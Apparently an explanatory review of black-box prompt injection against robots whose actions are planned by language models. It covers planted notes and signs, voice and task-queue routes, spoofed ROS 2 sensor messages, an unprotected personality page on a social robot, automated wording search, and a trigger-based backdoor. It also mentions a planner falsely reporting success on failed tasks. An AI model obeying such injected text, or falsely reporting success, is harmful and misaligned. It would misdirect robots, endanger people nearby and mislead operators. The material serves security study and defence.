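# Black-box prompt injection against robots controlled by language models: what the attacker needs and how the attacks work

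## How a language model controls a robot and how injected text reaches it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model, a model that takes text and produces text. The attacker places content in the model's input so that the model acts on the attacker's aims instead of those of the operator, the person or firm that runs the system. The attack can make software that answers questions give a false or harmful answer, and if the software plans a robot's actions, it can make the robot break a cup, deliver something to the wrong place or stop needlessly.

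Roboticists adopted language models because the models accept ordinary speech. Older planning software needed rules that engineers wrote by hand for each setting, but a language model can turn a sentence into a list of steps even in a kitchen nobody has written rules for. The planner is the part of the robot that does this, and it may be one model or a set of calls to it. Many planners use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the robot's code, but can still reach the planner through what people tell the robot and what the robot perceives.

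### From a sentence to a movement

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested prompt injection on a kitchen robot whose task was to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The experiments ran in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. The planner was LLaMAR, which was built for teams of robots but also runs with one (Morrison Orozco, Nayak and colleagues, 2024, *LLaMAR*). Its parts match the general scheme in the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026): a planning module, a translation module, an execution module and a feedback loop.

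The instruction reaches the planner as a sentence through the task interface, which can be a microphone, an app, a queue of jobs or a programming interface that other software calls.

A perception interface is any route by which information from cameras, microphones or other sensors reaches the model. LLaMAR gives the model a camera image, a written list of the objects in that image, and the robot's position and heading. Other designs omit the image. For example, the household robot in *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) has a "look around" function that returns a text description of where the robot is, which objects are nearby and what they stand on.

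A program then assembles the prompt, which is all the text and images the model receives for one decision. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, the task, notes from earlier steps, and the latest observations.

LLaMAR divides the planning among several model calls. One call breaks the job into subtasks, such as taking the lettuce to the fridge, and another chooses the next action. This subtask takes six actions: go to the lettuce, pick it up, go to the fridge, open it, put the lettuce in, and close the door.

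The model writes these actions as free text, but a robot can execute only a fixed set of skills. So a smaller language model compares each phrase with the permitted commands and picks the one closest in meaning. Morrison Orozco and colleagues found that this translation was right 96.7 per cent of the time. In one error, a request to go to the table sent the robot towards an armchair.

Each skill then starts a lower-level controller that produces the motion. For example, LLaMAR's robot navigates with a standard shortest-path search that doesn't involve the language model and works only for objects the robot has already encountered.

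After the robot moves, the system receives feedback, such as a new image, a new list of objects, or a note on whether the last action worked. In LLaMAR's original design, one model call proposes corrections after a failure and another decides which subtasks are complete. The cycle then repeats. This is a closed loop because the results of each action feed into the next decision.

The loop lets a robot recover from a failed grasp, but it is a weak check on the planner's errors because a language model also judges progress. Shaji and colleagues found that their planner reported success on failed tasks even with no attacker present. The loop can also bring a notice on the counter into the prompt again each time the camera passes it, so an attack that fails at one step may succeed at a later one.

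Planners of this kind also often make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In 2024, LLaMAR completed 66 per cent of its household tasks with two robots and GPT-4V. A count of failures under attack is therefore of little use unless the experimenters also ran the same tasks without the attack.

### Four fields in one prompt

The kitchen robot's prompt is simplified to four fields. LLaMAR's real templates have more, including lists of open and completed subtasks. Those lists carry over from earlier steps, so they count as memory in the table.

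| Field | What it holds in the kitchen | Can an outsider influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The robot's role, its list of skills, the required form of the answer | Not directly: the developer writes it and normally keeps it hidden |
| Task | The order to put bread, lettuce and tomato in the fridge | Yes, by reaching the task interface |
| Observations | Objects in view, the robot's position, the result of the last action, any writing that the robot can read | Yes, by placing something where the robot will perceive it |
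| Memory | A running summary of what the robot has seen and done, with its subtasks | Indirectly: the model writes it after reading the other fields |

Memory is the least obvious of the four. The planner itself can copy hostile text into memory, so an outsider doesn't need to break into the store. Nagaraja and colleagues observed this when a false warning entered through one robot's observations. The model recorded the warning in the team's shared memory, where it remained for later decisions.

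Some robots keep notes for much longer. Shaji and colleagues' planner saves a report in a searchable database at the end of each task and can retrieve the reports that look most similar to a new task. Nobody attacked this robot, but its design could let a misleading sentence persist beyond the task in which the robot first encountered it.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on defences for robots with language-model planners, lists the routes by which hostile content can arrive: direct text, text recognition in images, speech transcription, web retrieval, the robot's memory and messages from another agent. This list has more routes than the table, but each one still has to end in a field that the model reads. Once the words are in the prompt, it makes no difference to the attacker whether they came from a printed label or a bad speech transcript.

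The model cannot simply obey the task field and treat everything else as information, because a prompt does not enforce a separation between commands and data. In conventional software, a programmer can enforce one. For example, a properly written database query has a slot for a customer's name, and whatever the customer types there is treated as a name. In LLaMAR's templates, the task, observations and memory sit next to each other in one block of text, and their labels are also text. The model processes all of it as a single stream and produces the continuation that its training favours.

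Training can teach a model to give more weight to some parts of its input, and evidently does so to a degree, but nothing in the model's architecture enforces this. In a handful of kitchen runs, the model followed a plainly worded hostile order less often when it appeared among the observations than when it appeared in the task field. More persuasive wording nearly eliminated the difference.

Better labels would not solve a second problem, which is that facts are supposed to change what a robot does. If a genuine notice on the fridge says the cooling has failed, a competent robot should reconsider the lettuce. A planner that ignored all writing in its surroundings would be safer from this attack but worse at its job. An attacker can therefore leave out the order and supply a false fact, from which the model will derive the wrong action by ordinary reasoning. To resist this, the robot would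 need a way to tell which facts to trust, and the wording of a notice is seldom enough.

### Direct and indirect injection

The two basic forms of the attack come from work on text-only systems. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied applications built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and showed that simple handwritten user input could misdirect them. They examined goal hijacking, in which the input replaces the application's purpose with another, and prompt leaking, in which the input gets the model to reveal its hidden instructions. Prompt leaking is a reason to read "normally hidden" in the table with some caution, although an outsider who learns the system prompt still cannot rewrite it.

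Perez and Ribeiro's attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the user is innocent and an attacker plants text in material that the application is likely to fetch, such as a web page or an email. In a test with Microsoft's Bing Chat, web page text that was invisible to the human reader still affected the model. Their explanation was that such applications "blur the line between data and instructions", and they compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code.

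A robot fetches material merely by moving about with its camera on. The distinction therefore carries over with small changes. Direct injection goes through the task interface: somebody adds words to the kitchen order, perhaps by tampering with the job queue after an honest user has filled it. Indirect injection goes through the perception interface and leaves the order alone. Nagaraja and colleagues give a printed notice on a counter, a label on an appliance and a sign on a wall as examples. (They did not test the reading of such signs. LLaMAR has no text recognition, so they added the words straight to the list of observations.)

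A direct injection puts the attacker's aim in the task field, so every model call that reads the task receives it as part of the job. After an indirect injection, the prompt still contains the user's original order to fill the fridge. For the attack to work, the model must either follow the injected content over that order or treat breaking a mug or leaving the food on the counter as consistent with the order.

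Definitions of prompt injection from text-only work don't fit this second case well. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a general survey, describes prompt injection as user input disguised as system-level instructions. This covers a fake override in the task field but not the false notice about the fridge, which is presented as a fact and gives no instruction. For robots, it is more useful to define injection by where the content enters and whose aims it serves, regardless of its grammatical form.

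### Jailbreaks, backdoors and patches

Three other attacks can also end with a robot doing something harmful, and the literature does not always keep them apart from injection.

In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, whereas an injection can ask for something the developer allows. For example, a kitchen robot is allowed to put the tomato in the bin, and an injected instruction to do so is an attack only because the operator wanted the tomato in the fridge. A filter that looks for dangerous requests may therefore not block it.

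A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model so that a chosen trigger sets it off later. According to Popular Science, in a Binghamton University demonstration in October 2026, a two-letter trigger at the end of a request to cut an apple made a robot bring a plastic knife down on a fake hand. The method comes from *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), which leaves the main language model unchanged and plants the behaviour in a small set of extra parameters that adapt the model to a robot's particular job. The attacker must supply the training data for those parameters or gain access to the process that tunes them.

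This is much more access than a black-box attacker has. A trigger can be a nonsense word, because training has tied it to the harmful plan and the rest of the sentence hardly matters. Injected text must work through its meaning, because no one has trained the model to respond to it.

An adversarial patch is meant to make a vision system misidentify what is in front of it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes attacks that do this by altering pixel values in a digital image or by changing physical things such as road signs. Many of these methods use full access to the vision model to calculate the pattern, though the survey also lists black-box versions. A patch might make the robot take a fridge for a cupboard. If the fridge carries an injected notice instead, the robot identifies the fridge and reads the notice correctly, and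 the error arises when the planner interprets what the words mean for its task. More accurate vision would help against the patch but could make the notice more effective, since the robot would read it more reliably.

### Planners and models that output motor commands

The kitchen robot's planner produces text, which other software turns into movement. A vision-language-action model, such as OpenVLA or π0, instead takes images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's actions directly.

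Researchers disagree somewhat about where such models belong in a robot, though both views can be true of different machines. Shaji and colleagues call them reactive execution models that cannot deliberate, and place them at the level of single skills, where one might someday carry out the "pick up the lettuce" that a planner requests. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, put them in the same layer as planning and control, and write that end-to-end models now drive high-level behaviour.

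A text planner writes a plan that a person or a program can inspect before the arm moves. A model that outputs motor commands directly need not produce one. At least in its plain form, it also does not write subtasks or a memory in words, so it lacks some of the paths by which injected text spreads through LLaMAR. An attack success rate for one kind of system is therefore a poor guide to the other. In a robot that combines them, injected text could lead the planner to request the wrong skill, and a patch could make the action model perform a correctly requested skill on the wrong object.

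## What a black-box attacker knows and where the attacker can write

At each step of the closed loop, the planner reads the four fields of the prompt (the system prompt *s*, the task *u*, the observations *o* and the memory *m*) and chooses an action. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 attacks, describes the same loop in finer steps. The attacker's goal *G* is a condition on *w*, the state of the world when the robot stops, for example that the mug is broken or the lettuce is in the bin.

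To bring this about, the attacker inserts content *d*, either into *u* (direct injection) or into *o* (indirect injection). The choice of *d* is limited to a set *D*. Someone with a sheet of paper, for instance, can use only what fits on the sheet and what the camera can read from a distance. The attacker also has to choose without knowing everything that the planner will read. Call the unknown part *z*. It may include the system prompt, the user's exact order and the angle from which the camera will pass the counter. The attacker then looks for the *d* in *D* that maximises

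`E_z[ P(G | d, z) ]`

Here P(G | d, z) is the probability that *G* holds in the final state, given the inserted content *d* and the unknowns *z*, and E_z is the average over the values of *z* that the attacker considers plausible.

*G* need not be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* gives the example of a hospital robot with orders to take medicine to one nurse station. The robot follows a printed notice that the station has closed and goes to another. Every movement on the way is safe, but the medicine ends up in the wrong place. Some goals, such as filming a private office or wasting ten minutes, leave every object where it should be, so *w* has to include the robot's stored data and the time.

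Published versions of the formula differ mainly in what they put into *z*. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) average over everything a user might ask, because their attacker never hears the user. In *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which concerns wearable cameras, the attacker knows the type of scene and averages over likely questions about it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs to misdirect drones and vehicles. Their attacker knows the place but not the exact camera frame, so they add up successes over a set of sample images.

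All three formulas score the model's output, but the robot still has to turn that output into a movement, and the movement has to bring about *G*. A high score can also overstate the attack's effect, because the model may give the attacker's preferred answer without an attack. In a driving task, one of Burbano and colleagues' models did so about 29 per cent of the time with no sign in view.

### What "black box" leaves open

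Attackers who all lack the model's weights and the robot's code can still differ in four respects:

- Knowledge of the system makes *z* smaller.
- Query access lets the attacker estimate P(G | d, z) by trying out wordings instead of guessing.
- Write access determines *D*.
- Physical or network presence, meaning where the attacker has to be, does not appear in the formula, but it limits who can get write access at all.

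Papers differ most in how much their attacker knows. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) study software agents that handle email and bank accounts. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except the key. Their black-box attacker therefore knows the prompt template and every tool the agent can call. In the kitchen study, Nagaraja and colleagues assume an attacker who knows that a language model does the planning, can see the surroundings and the robots' names, and may know the kind of task, but never sees the prompt.

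Even a visitor can learn a robot's name, because people say it aloud in front of the robot, and knowing the name can help an attacker. In a small experiment, Ling and colleagues gave four vision-language models a name and found that they tended to follow text in an image when it matched that name.

Knowing the user's exact task may matter less than expected. Hofer and colleagues compared injections tuned for one known task with ones tuned to work across many, and the general ones did as well or better. They attribute this partly to the prompt already describing the agent's tools and surroundings, so injected text can steer the model towards them without spelling them out. By the same reasoning, a note in the kitchen need not name the robot's skills, because the planner already has a list of them.

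Query access seems to matter more than access to the model's weights. Hofer and colleagues compared a search method that uses the model's gradients, and so needs the weights, with one that needs only its replies. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the replies-only method succeeded in 45.2 per cent of attempts and the gradient method in 24.1 per cent. They attribute the gap to the gradient method's instability when run with a reasonable amount of computing. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects an agent less than one might expect. But wordings tuned on the small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, and even a search against GPT-5 itself succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. These were software agents, and robot planners may differ, but an attacker who can rehearse on the target clearly has an advantage.

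Researchers use "black-box" for attacks on both sides of that line. Ling and colleagues assume the attacker cannot rent, copy or probe the device. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), on injection through images, lets the attacker call the model's programming interface but not see its logits, the raw scores used to pick each word. Burbano and colleagues let the attacker see logits too.

Write access can mean adding text or replacing it. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection, the attacker can insert text at marked places in a document, message or tool result but cannot delete or reorder what is already there. The honest content stays in the prompt and competes with the injected text. An attacker who can overwrite a sensor reading faces no such competition. (The benchmark is also a good example of hidden knowledge. The program that writes its injections cannot see the weights,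 but it receives the user's request, an acceptable outcome and the criteria for success.)

The line between *u* and *o* depends on the robot. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested a simulated wheeled robot that takes its destination from labels on objects. The camera reads a label, and the text goes to the model as an instruction. Someone who changes a label therefore writes to the task and the observations at once, and the injected text has no separate user order to overcome. In another of Dorzhiev's set-ups, the software pastes a written summary of the laser range readings into the system prompt, so false readings reach the one field that outsiders supposedly cannot change. It makes more sense to classify content by its source than by where a developer pastes it, so the summary is an observation.

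A single scale cannot capture both what an attacker knows and where the attacker can write. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use such models, and graded each by how much of the system the attacker or defender can see: none, black-box, grey-box or white-box. An attacker who sees nothing of the model but can send messages inside the robot does not fit naturally on that scale. Liu, Guo and colleagues add a "system-level" attacker for such cases and treat physical proximity as a separate dimension. But their black-box attacker can supply language, move objects or query the model, so that category still combines write access with query access.

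### Five robot studies under one label

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. A printed note lay below the baskets. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PINA*, attacked agents that navigate by following written directions.

| Study | What the attacker knows | Rehearsal | Where the attacker writes | Where the attacker has to be |
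|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagaraja and colleagues | That a language model plans; the surroundings; the robots' names | None in the stated threat model | The task or the list of observations | In the task software, or in the room |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | What the table looks like and roughly what the job is | None: fixed notes | One printed note in a standard place | At the table |
| Burbano and colleagues | The system prompt, the task and the general scene | Queries to the target model | A sign in the camera's view | Near the vehicle's route, without touching it |
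| Liu, He and colleagues | The target's architecture, formats and general behaviour | Repeated trials on a surrogate | Text in an external input | Not specified |
| Dorzhiev, labels | The robot's workplace | Not specified | Labels on objects | In the workplace |
| Dorzhiev, filter | The rules of the filter that screens inputs | Not specified | Text that has to pass the filter | Not specified |
| Dorzhiev, messages | The internal message channels | Not specified | Sensor messages inside the robot's software | On the robot's network or computer |

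All of these attackers are black-box in the minimal sense, since none has the weights or the source code. A more useful test is whether an outsider could learn everything the attack requires by watching the robot work.

The attacker with the printed notes most easily qualifies as black-box, because Samarakoon and colleagues used the same twenty notes on every model and left optimising the wording to future work. The notes refer to the baskets by colour, and some warn the robot away from the blue one, which helps only an attacker who knows that fruit belongs there. But the attacker could have learned that by looking at the table, because the blue basket already had fruit in it.

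The kitchen attacker also counts as black-box, at least as Nagaraja and colleagues describe that person. One kind of wording they use imitates the simulator's commands, which they justify by saying that the commands are public and that an observer could infer them from the robot's behaviour. Their later experiments fit the description less well. To get past a defence, they tried twelve increasingly elaborate variants of one message and inspected what the planner wrote into its subtask list and memory. That amounts to query access, and it showed them more than most queries would, whereas a visitor to the kitchen would see only what the robots did.

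Burbano and colleagues' attack would be better called "grey-box" because the attacker knows the system prompt. They justify this assumption by saying that product documents and leaks often reveal the prompt. But developers program a planner partly by writing its system prompt, so reading the prompt is close to reading source code. The model that proposes signs also receives the target's prompt and can reuse keywords from it. Prompt leaking, which Perez and Ribeiro demonstrated, would be hard to use here because it needs an interface that returns text, and a person holding up a sign to a drone sees only where the drone goes.

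In *PINA*, the attacker builds a surrogate simulator that matches the target in architecture, input and output formats, and general behaviour, then improves the wording of the injection on it over many rounds. In the experiments, the surrogate was NavGPT, an indoor navigation agent, running on GPT-3.5. One of the three targets was the same system, so the attacker had already tested the wording on it. The wordings also worked on NavGPT with GPT-4, where only the model was new, and on an outdoor drone agent built by other researchers. The drone test comes closest to the attack in the paper's threat model.

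Dorzhiev's attacker who changes labels is black-box by any standard. The attacker who knows the filter's rules is black-box with respect to the model but white-box with respect to the defence. The attacker who publishes sensor messages cannot see into the model either, but calling them black-box leaves out the most important fact, that they are already inside the robot's network.

A designer deciding how much protection a robot needs has good reason to assume a capable attacker, and *CHAI* is more informative for that purpose. Success rates with fixed notes are something like a lower bound, since an attacker who can test and adapt the wording should do at least as well with the same sheet of paper. The kitchen study doesn't fit neatly with either. Its attacker knows little, but the words reach the prompt without any reading errors, which is why Nagaraja and colleagues call their success rates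 an upper bound.

### How an order and a camera image cross the trust boundaries

In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) trace where untrusted data enters a robot system. Their example is a ground robot connected wirelessly to an edge server, which runs the planning software and calls a language model in the cloud.

They draw two trust boundaries, one around the edge server and one around the robot. A trust boundary is a line where data enters or leaves a part of the system that the operator controls. The user, a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the cloud model, outside data services and the physical surroundings are outside both boundaries. They use STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats ranging from impersonation to denial of service, to examine each of the six kinds of connection where data crosses a boundary.

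Suppose a user submits an order containing hostile text. The order enters the edge server through the user interface, which checks its form but cannot detect hostile intent. A coordinating program passes it to a prompt builder, which adds the session memory, the standing rules and a description of the scene. The server sends the prompt to the cloud model, which returns a plan. The coordinating program matches the plan's steps to the robot's skills and sends commands over the wireless link, and the robot carries them out. The attack has then crossed from user to server, server to cloud model, server to robot, and robot to surroundings.

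A sign in front of the fixed camera also reaches the prompt, but by a longer route. The camera sends its video to the edge server, where a vision encoder turns the picture into a written description of the scene. The prompt builder puts this description next to the legitimate order, and from there the two routes are identical. If the sign faces the robot's own camera instead, the robot sends the image to the server over the wireless link.

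Ordinary security checks would catch neither attack. A login shows who sent the order but not whether the order is harmless. Authenticating the video feed would show that the picture came from the right camera, so footage of a real sheet of paper would pass. The sheet affects the planner only when the server turns the picture into words. In the system that *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* models, no component after the user interface independently checks whether the plan is safe, so safety depends entirely on the cloud model's training.

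The paper also describes a route that doesn't require the attacker to be near the robot. While planning, the cloud model may consult an outside service, such as a knowledge base, and an attacker who controls that service can put instructions in its reply. The edge server has no record of this exchange because it takes place entirely on the model provider's side.

This is an analysis on paper, with tests on a physical robot left to future work. The number of crossings also depends on the design. Running the language model on the robot would remove the cloud connection and attacks on it, but the camera would still capture the sign.

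### From leaving a note to writing internal messages

For a robot that works among the public, the kinds of access an attacker might have are, roughly from easiest to hardest to get: leaving a note, speaking nearby, holding a user account, altering a task queue, gaining network access, and writing to the robot's internal messages. This order can change with the setting. A distant criminal may find it easier to steal a password than to enter a locked hospital ward, and a drone is hard to touch but communicates over long distances by radio. Access that is harder to get also tends to give the attacker other ways to do harm, so prompt injection adds less.

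An attacker can leave a note near the robot's route in a few seconds and be gone before the robot arrives. The robot's camera has to pass close enough to capture the text legibly before somebody throws the note away. If the planner copies the text into memory, it can keep affecting the robot after the note is gone. Injection adds the most to what this kind of attacker can do, because someone who can only leave a note has no other obvious way to redirect the robot without touching it.

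An attacker who speaks to the robot must be within earshot at the right moment, and other people can probably hear too. The effect depends on what the microphone is for. If the robot takes voice orders without checking who is talking, a stranger's sentence arrives as *u*, with the same authority as the owner's. If the microphone only monitors the surroundings, the sentence is part of *o*. Dorzhiev's robot also blurs this distinction, because transcribed speech enters the same channel as the text of the labels.

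A user account gives access to *u* from anywhere. The attacker may be a legitimate customer or have stolen a password. An account holder can simply order anything the robot is allowed to do. Hostile wording is useful when the account has limited rights, or when the model would refuse a plain request, in which case the attack is a jailbreak.

To alter a task queue, an attacker needs access to the software that stores or forwards jobs, and ordinary users seldom have this access. However, text that the attacker adds to an order carries the authority of the person who placed the order. The attacker could replace the whole order, but adding to it is less conspicuous because the robot may still do the original job.

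If the connections are unprotected, an attacker on the network can change the incoming order, the prompt sent to the model, the plan the model returns or the commands between server and robot. Prompt injection is still possible from this position, but there is much less need for it because the attacker can replace the plan directly.

Some attacks require more access because the attacker writes to the robot's internal messages. Many robots run on ROS 2, a software framework whose components exchange messages on named channels. By default, ROS 2 does not authenticate senders, so any program that can reach the network can publish messages. Dorzhiev's attacker uses this to send false laser readings ten times a second. Dorzhiev concedes that the same attacker could publish motor commands and take over the robot outright, but gives two reasons for the experiment. First, false readings cause the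 planner itself to issue the wrong command, so the logs look consistent and a monitor that trusts the planner's commands would not detect the attack. Second, the experiment tests whether the model checks its sensor readings against other evidence before acting on them. Those are good reasons to study the attack, but we can infer little from its success rate about what a visitor with a sheet of paper could do.

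## Attacks through the task instruction

Attackers who can put words into a robot's task field differ in how much of the legitimate order they can see and change. Someone speaking to a voice-controlled robot can add a sentence but can't remove what the owner said earlier. *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant robot that takes food to the wrong table after a misleading spoken command. At the other extreme, someone who controls the connection between the robot and a cloud model can rewrite the entire prompt.

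| Route | What the attacker can change | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking near the robot | Adds a sentence, while the owner's order stays in place | What the robot says and does |
| A user account | The attacker's own orders | Replies to those orders |
| A task queue or programming interface | Other people's orders, by adding words or replacing them | Orders waiting in the queue |
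| The connection to a cloud model | Any part of the prompt, and the plan that comes back | The whole exchange |
| An exposed configuration page | The system prompt | Whatever settings the page shows |

Huang and colleagues define a black-box attacker as someone with no inside knowledge who reaches the robot only through user inputs such as voice or text. The first two rows fit this definition. The other three usually require a security failure as well. For instance, an interceptor fails if the robot encrypts its connection and checks that it is talking to the real server. An interceptor who succeeds can read the system prompt, so "black-box" no longer fits very well.

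In their survey of attacks on robots, Liu and colleagues found that most work focuses on perception and the interfaces that carry out actions, and they call middleware and networking underexplored. They warn that the number of papers reflects researchers' interest, not the risk in deployment.

Programming interfaces without a login are easy to find, at least in amateur code. Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, searched public code for robot applications built with three popular web frameworks. Of 59 repositories, 12 held a genuine application, and 11 of those were still available when they read the source. Ten let anyone who could reach the program change the robot's state without logging in, and the eleventh was open because of its framework's default settings. One of the ten passed on motor commands, and another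 had a shutdown function for a receptionist robot. These were hobby and student projects, so the share of commercial robots with open interfaces is unknown.

### A social robot with an open configuration page

Akingbola and colleagues also attacked a commercial product, the Reachy Mini Lite from Pollen Robotics. This small social robot has a camera, microphones, a speaker and a motorised head. Its software runs on an ordinary PC and sends the conversation to a language model in the cloud. The PC can also run a web page where the owner chooses or writes a "personality", which consists mainly of the system prompt.

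When the owner switched this page on, it accepted connections from every device on the local network without requiring a password. Another service in the same software accepted connections only from the PC itself, so the developers could have restricted the page in the same way.

The researchers first tried direct injection, typing eleven handwritten prompts into a version of the software that took text instead of speech. In these prompts, they claimed false identities, asked for the system prompt, requested forbidden tools, or tried to bypass safety rules or corrupt the robot's memory. They counted all eleven as failures, including one in which the model accepted a false claim that the speaker was an administrator and saved it to the robot's permanent memory. They counted that attempt as a failure because no unauthorised behaviour followed in that session, but it could be considered a partial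 success because the claim remained in memory for later sessions.

They then used the configuration page instead of the conversation. One web request saved a new personality and a second activated it, which together took less than two seconds. They did this once from the PC and once from another device on the network. The robot began answering in French after the first attack and in Spanish after the second. The new personality remained after the software restarted.

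The attacker must be on the same network as the robot, as a house guest or a visitor to a care home often is, but needs no password, physical contact with the robot or knowledge of the old system prompt. Many office and guest networks stop devices from contacting each other, which would block the attack. Akingbola and colleagues also tried the attack from outside the network, through a web page that somebody on the network opens. That page could save a hostile personality but not activate it.

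The eleven failures and two successes come from different kinds of attack. A prompt typed into the conversation has to override the developer's instructions, whereas the configuration attack removes those instructions before the model reads anything. Better training against injection would not help, because the model no longer sees any conflicting instructions. The configuration attack targets the system prompt rather than the task field. Outsiders normally cannot write the system prompt, but they can if the page for editing it is left open.

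The researchers chose a change of language as a harmless, visible proof of control. They suggest that an attacker could also spy through the camera or have the robot persuade a care-home resident to do something, but they tested neither.

### Two kinds of hostile order in 2024

Zhang and colleagues ran one of the earlier tests of direct injection on a robot. In a simulator, a small wheeled robot had to find a red can in a room with walls, footballs and a second robot that moved randomly. GPT-4o, then a leading vision-language model, controlled the robot's movements based on a camera image, a picture drawn from laser distance readings and a human instruction. The system prompt contained the robot's assigned task, so anything an attacker wrote in the human-instruction field had to compete with that task.

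The attacks used two kinds of order. Some were openly harmful, such as an order to drive into a wall. Others sounded sensible but conflicted with the robot's task, such as an order to turn away from the object it was looking for. The model had to report whether it was under attack. With no warning in its prompt, it flagged between 19 and 33 per cent of the openly harmful orders and none of the sensible-sounding ones. Robots often turn away from objects, and this order was hostile only because the object was the target.

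The researchers scored each trial 1 if the robot reached the can within 100 seconds. Otherwise the trial got a lower score that depended on the number of steps and on whether the robot had run out of time or had an accident. Under openly harmful orders, the average score fell from 0.5 with no attack to 0.13 at the highest attack rate. Some of this drop came from needless stops, because the scoring put trials ended by a separate safety program in the same category as crashes. The program compared each planned movement with the laser readings, requested a new command from the model if the movement looked unsafe, and ended the trial after repeated failures.

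Adding a warning to the prompt raised detection of the sensible-sounding orders to between 13 and 54 per cent. The paper's headline figure, an overall improvement of 30.8 per cent, averages relative gains in detection and mission score, then subtracts the extra computing and waiting time, so it doesn't measure the reduction in successful attacks. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The difference between the two kinds of order probably matters more.

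### PINA: searching for wording that makes a robot lose its way

Zhang and colleagues wrote their malicious instructions by hand. Liu and colleagues automated this step in *PINA*. Their attacker practices on the indoor navigation agent NavGPT, using 100 sets of directions through buildings. The automated search needs two kinds of feedback.

The first is how badly the surrogate navigated. The program measures this with a weighted score that combines route length, distance from the target, whether the agent arrived, and path efficiency. Liu and colleagues used several measures because the definition of success varies between robots, and they say this breadth is why the wording also works on other agents.

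A navigation score can show that a wording worked but not which words were responsible. The second kind of feedback therefore comes from a stand-in model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which reads the directions with and without the injected text. Because Llama 2 is an open model, the attacker can see the probability it gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program measures how far the injection shifts these probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

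`D = Σ_v P_att(v) · log( P_att(v) / P_ori(v) )`

Here P_ori(v) is the probability of token *v* after the original directions and P_att(v) is its probability after the attacked ones. The program averages *D* over all positions in the text. A value of zero means that the injection did not change the stand-in's predictions. The program also marks the positions where the model's confidence changed most, to show which words may have had an effect. Further model calls turn both kinds of feedback into written criticism and revise the wording until the navigation score passes a threshold or the rounds run out.

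The simulator contributed more to the attack's success than the stand-in model did. When Liu and colleagues removed the stand-in model and kept the simulator, the attack success rate on NavGPT fell only from 75 to 69.25 per cent.

They compared the optimised wording with four simpler kinds of injection:

| Injected text | Indoor agent, GPT-3.5 | Indoor agent, GPT-4 | Outdoor agent |
|---|---|---|---|
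| Plain hostile text | 25% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Text set off by special characters | 37.5% | 12.5% | 75.9% |
| Text that tells the model to disregard its context | 18.75% | 6.2% | 84.6% |
| A combination of these | 50% | 50% | 84.2% |
| Wording optimised by PINA | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Plain text never worked on the indoor agent with GPT-4, but wording tuned on GPT-3.5 worked as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5. A planner's resistance to crude injections is therefore weak evidence that it would resist one tuned on another model. The only defence tested, a reminder of the original goal, made only a small difference. It is less clear whether tuned wording would transfer to much newer models, since Hofer and colleagues could not get theirs to work on GPT-5.

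In this table, an attack sample counts as successful if the agent's path efficiency falls by more than five standard deviations. The attacker's goal *G* is therefore only to make the mission fail, whether the agent stops early, wanders or ends up in the wrong room. Any of these is a real harm if the robot is carrying medicine. But the results don't show that the attacker could send the robot to a chosen room, which is probably harder because few of the robot's possible paths end there.

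The indoor agent also navigated badly when nobody attacked it. The usual measure of path efficiency is success weighted by path length, or SPL:

`SPL = (1/N) · Σ_i S_i · l_i / max(p_i, l_i)`

For each of *N* routes, S_i is 1 if the agent arrives and 0 if it doesn't, l_i is the length of the shortest path and p_i is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that always arrives by the shortest path scores 100 per cent. Before any attack, NavGPT scored 14.30 with GPT-3.5 and 20 with GPT-4, and the optimised wording lowered these scores to 3.56 and 5.63. With GPT-3.5, the average navigation error rose only from 8.49 to 8.76, so the agent was already straying almost as far from its route. It made few good trips even without the attack, so the 75 per cent rate can't mean that the attack spoiled three in four good trips.

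The number of tests was probably small too. Liu and colleagues don't say how many attack samples they used, but all ten indoor rates in the table are multiples of one-sixteenth, allowing for rounding. If there were sixteen samples, the optimised wording succeeded twelve times and the best simple wording eight times.

The outdoor failures can be attributed more clearly to the injected text, because that agent, a drone planner, always completed its task without an attack. However, Liu and colleagues counted any deviation from the route as a complete failure, and under that rule attacks in plain text already succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time. Optimising the wording had a clearer effect on the size of the error, which was 25.64 with plain text and 81.55 with the optimised text.

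### Failures from harmless rewording

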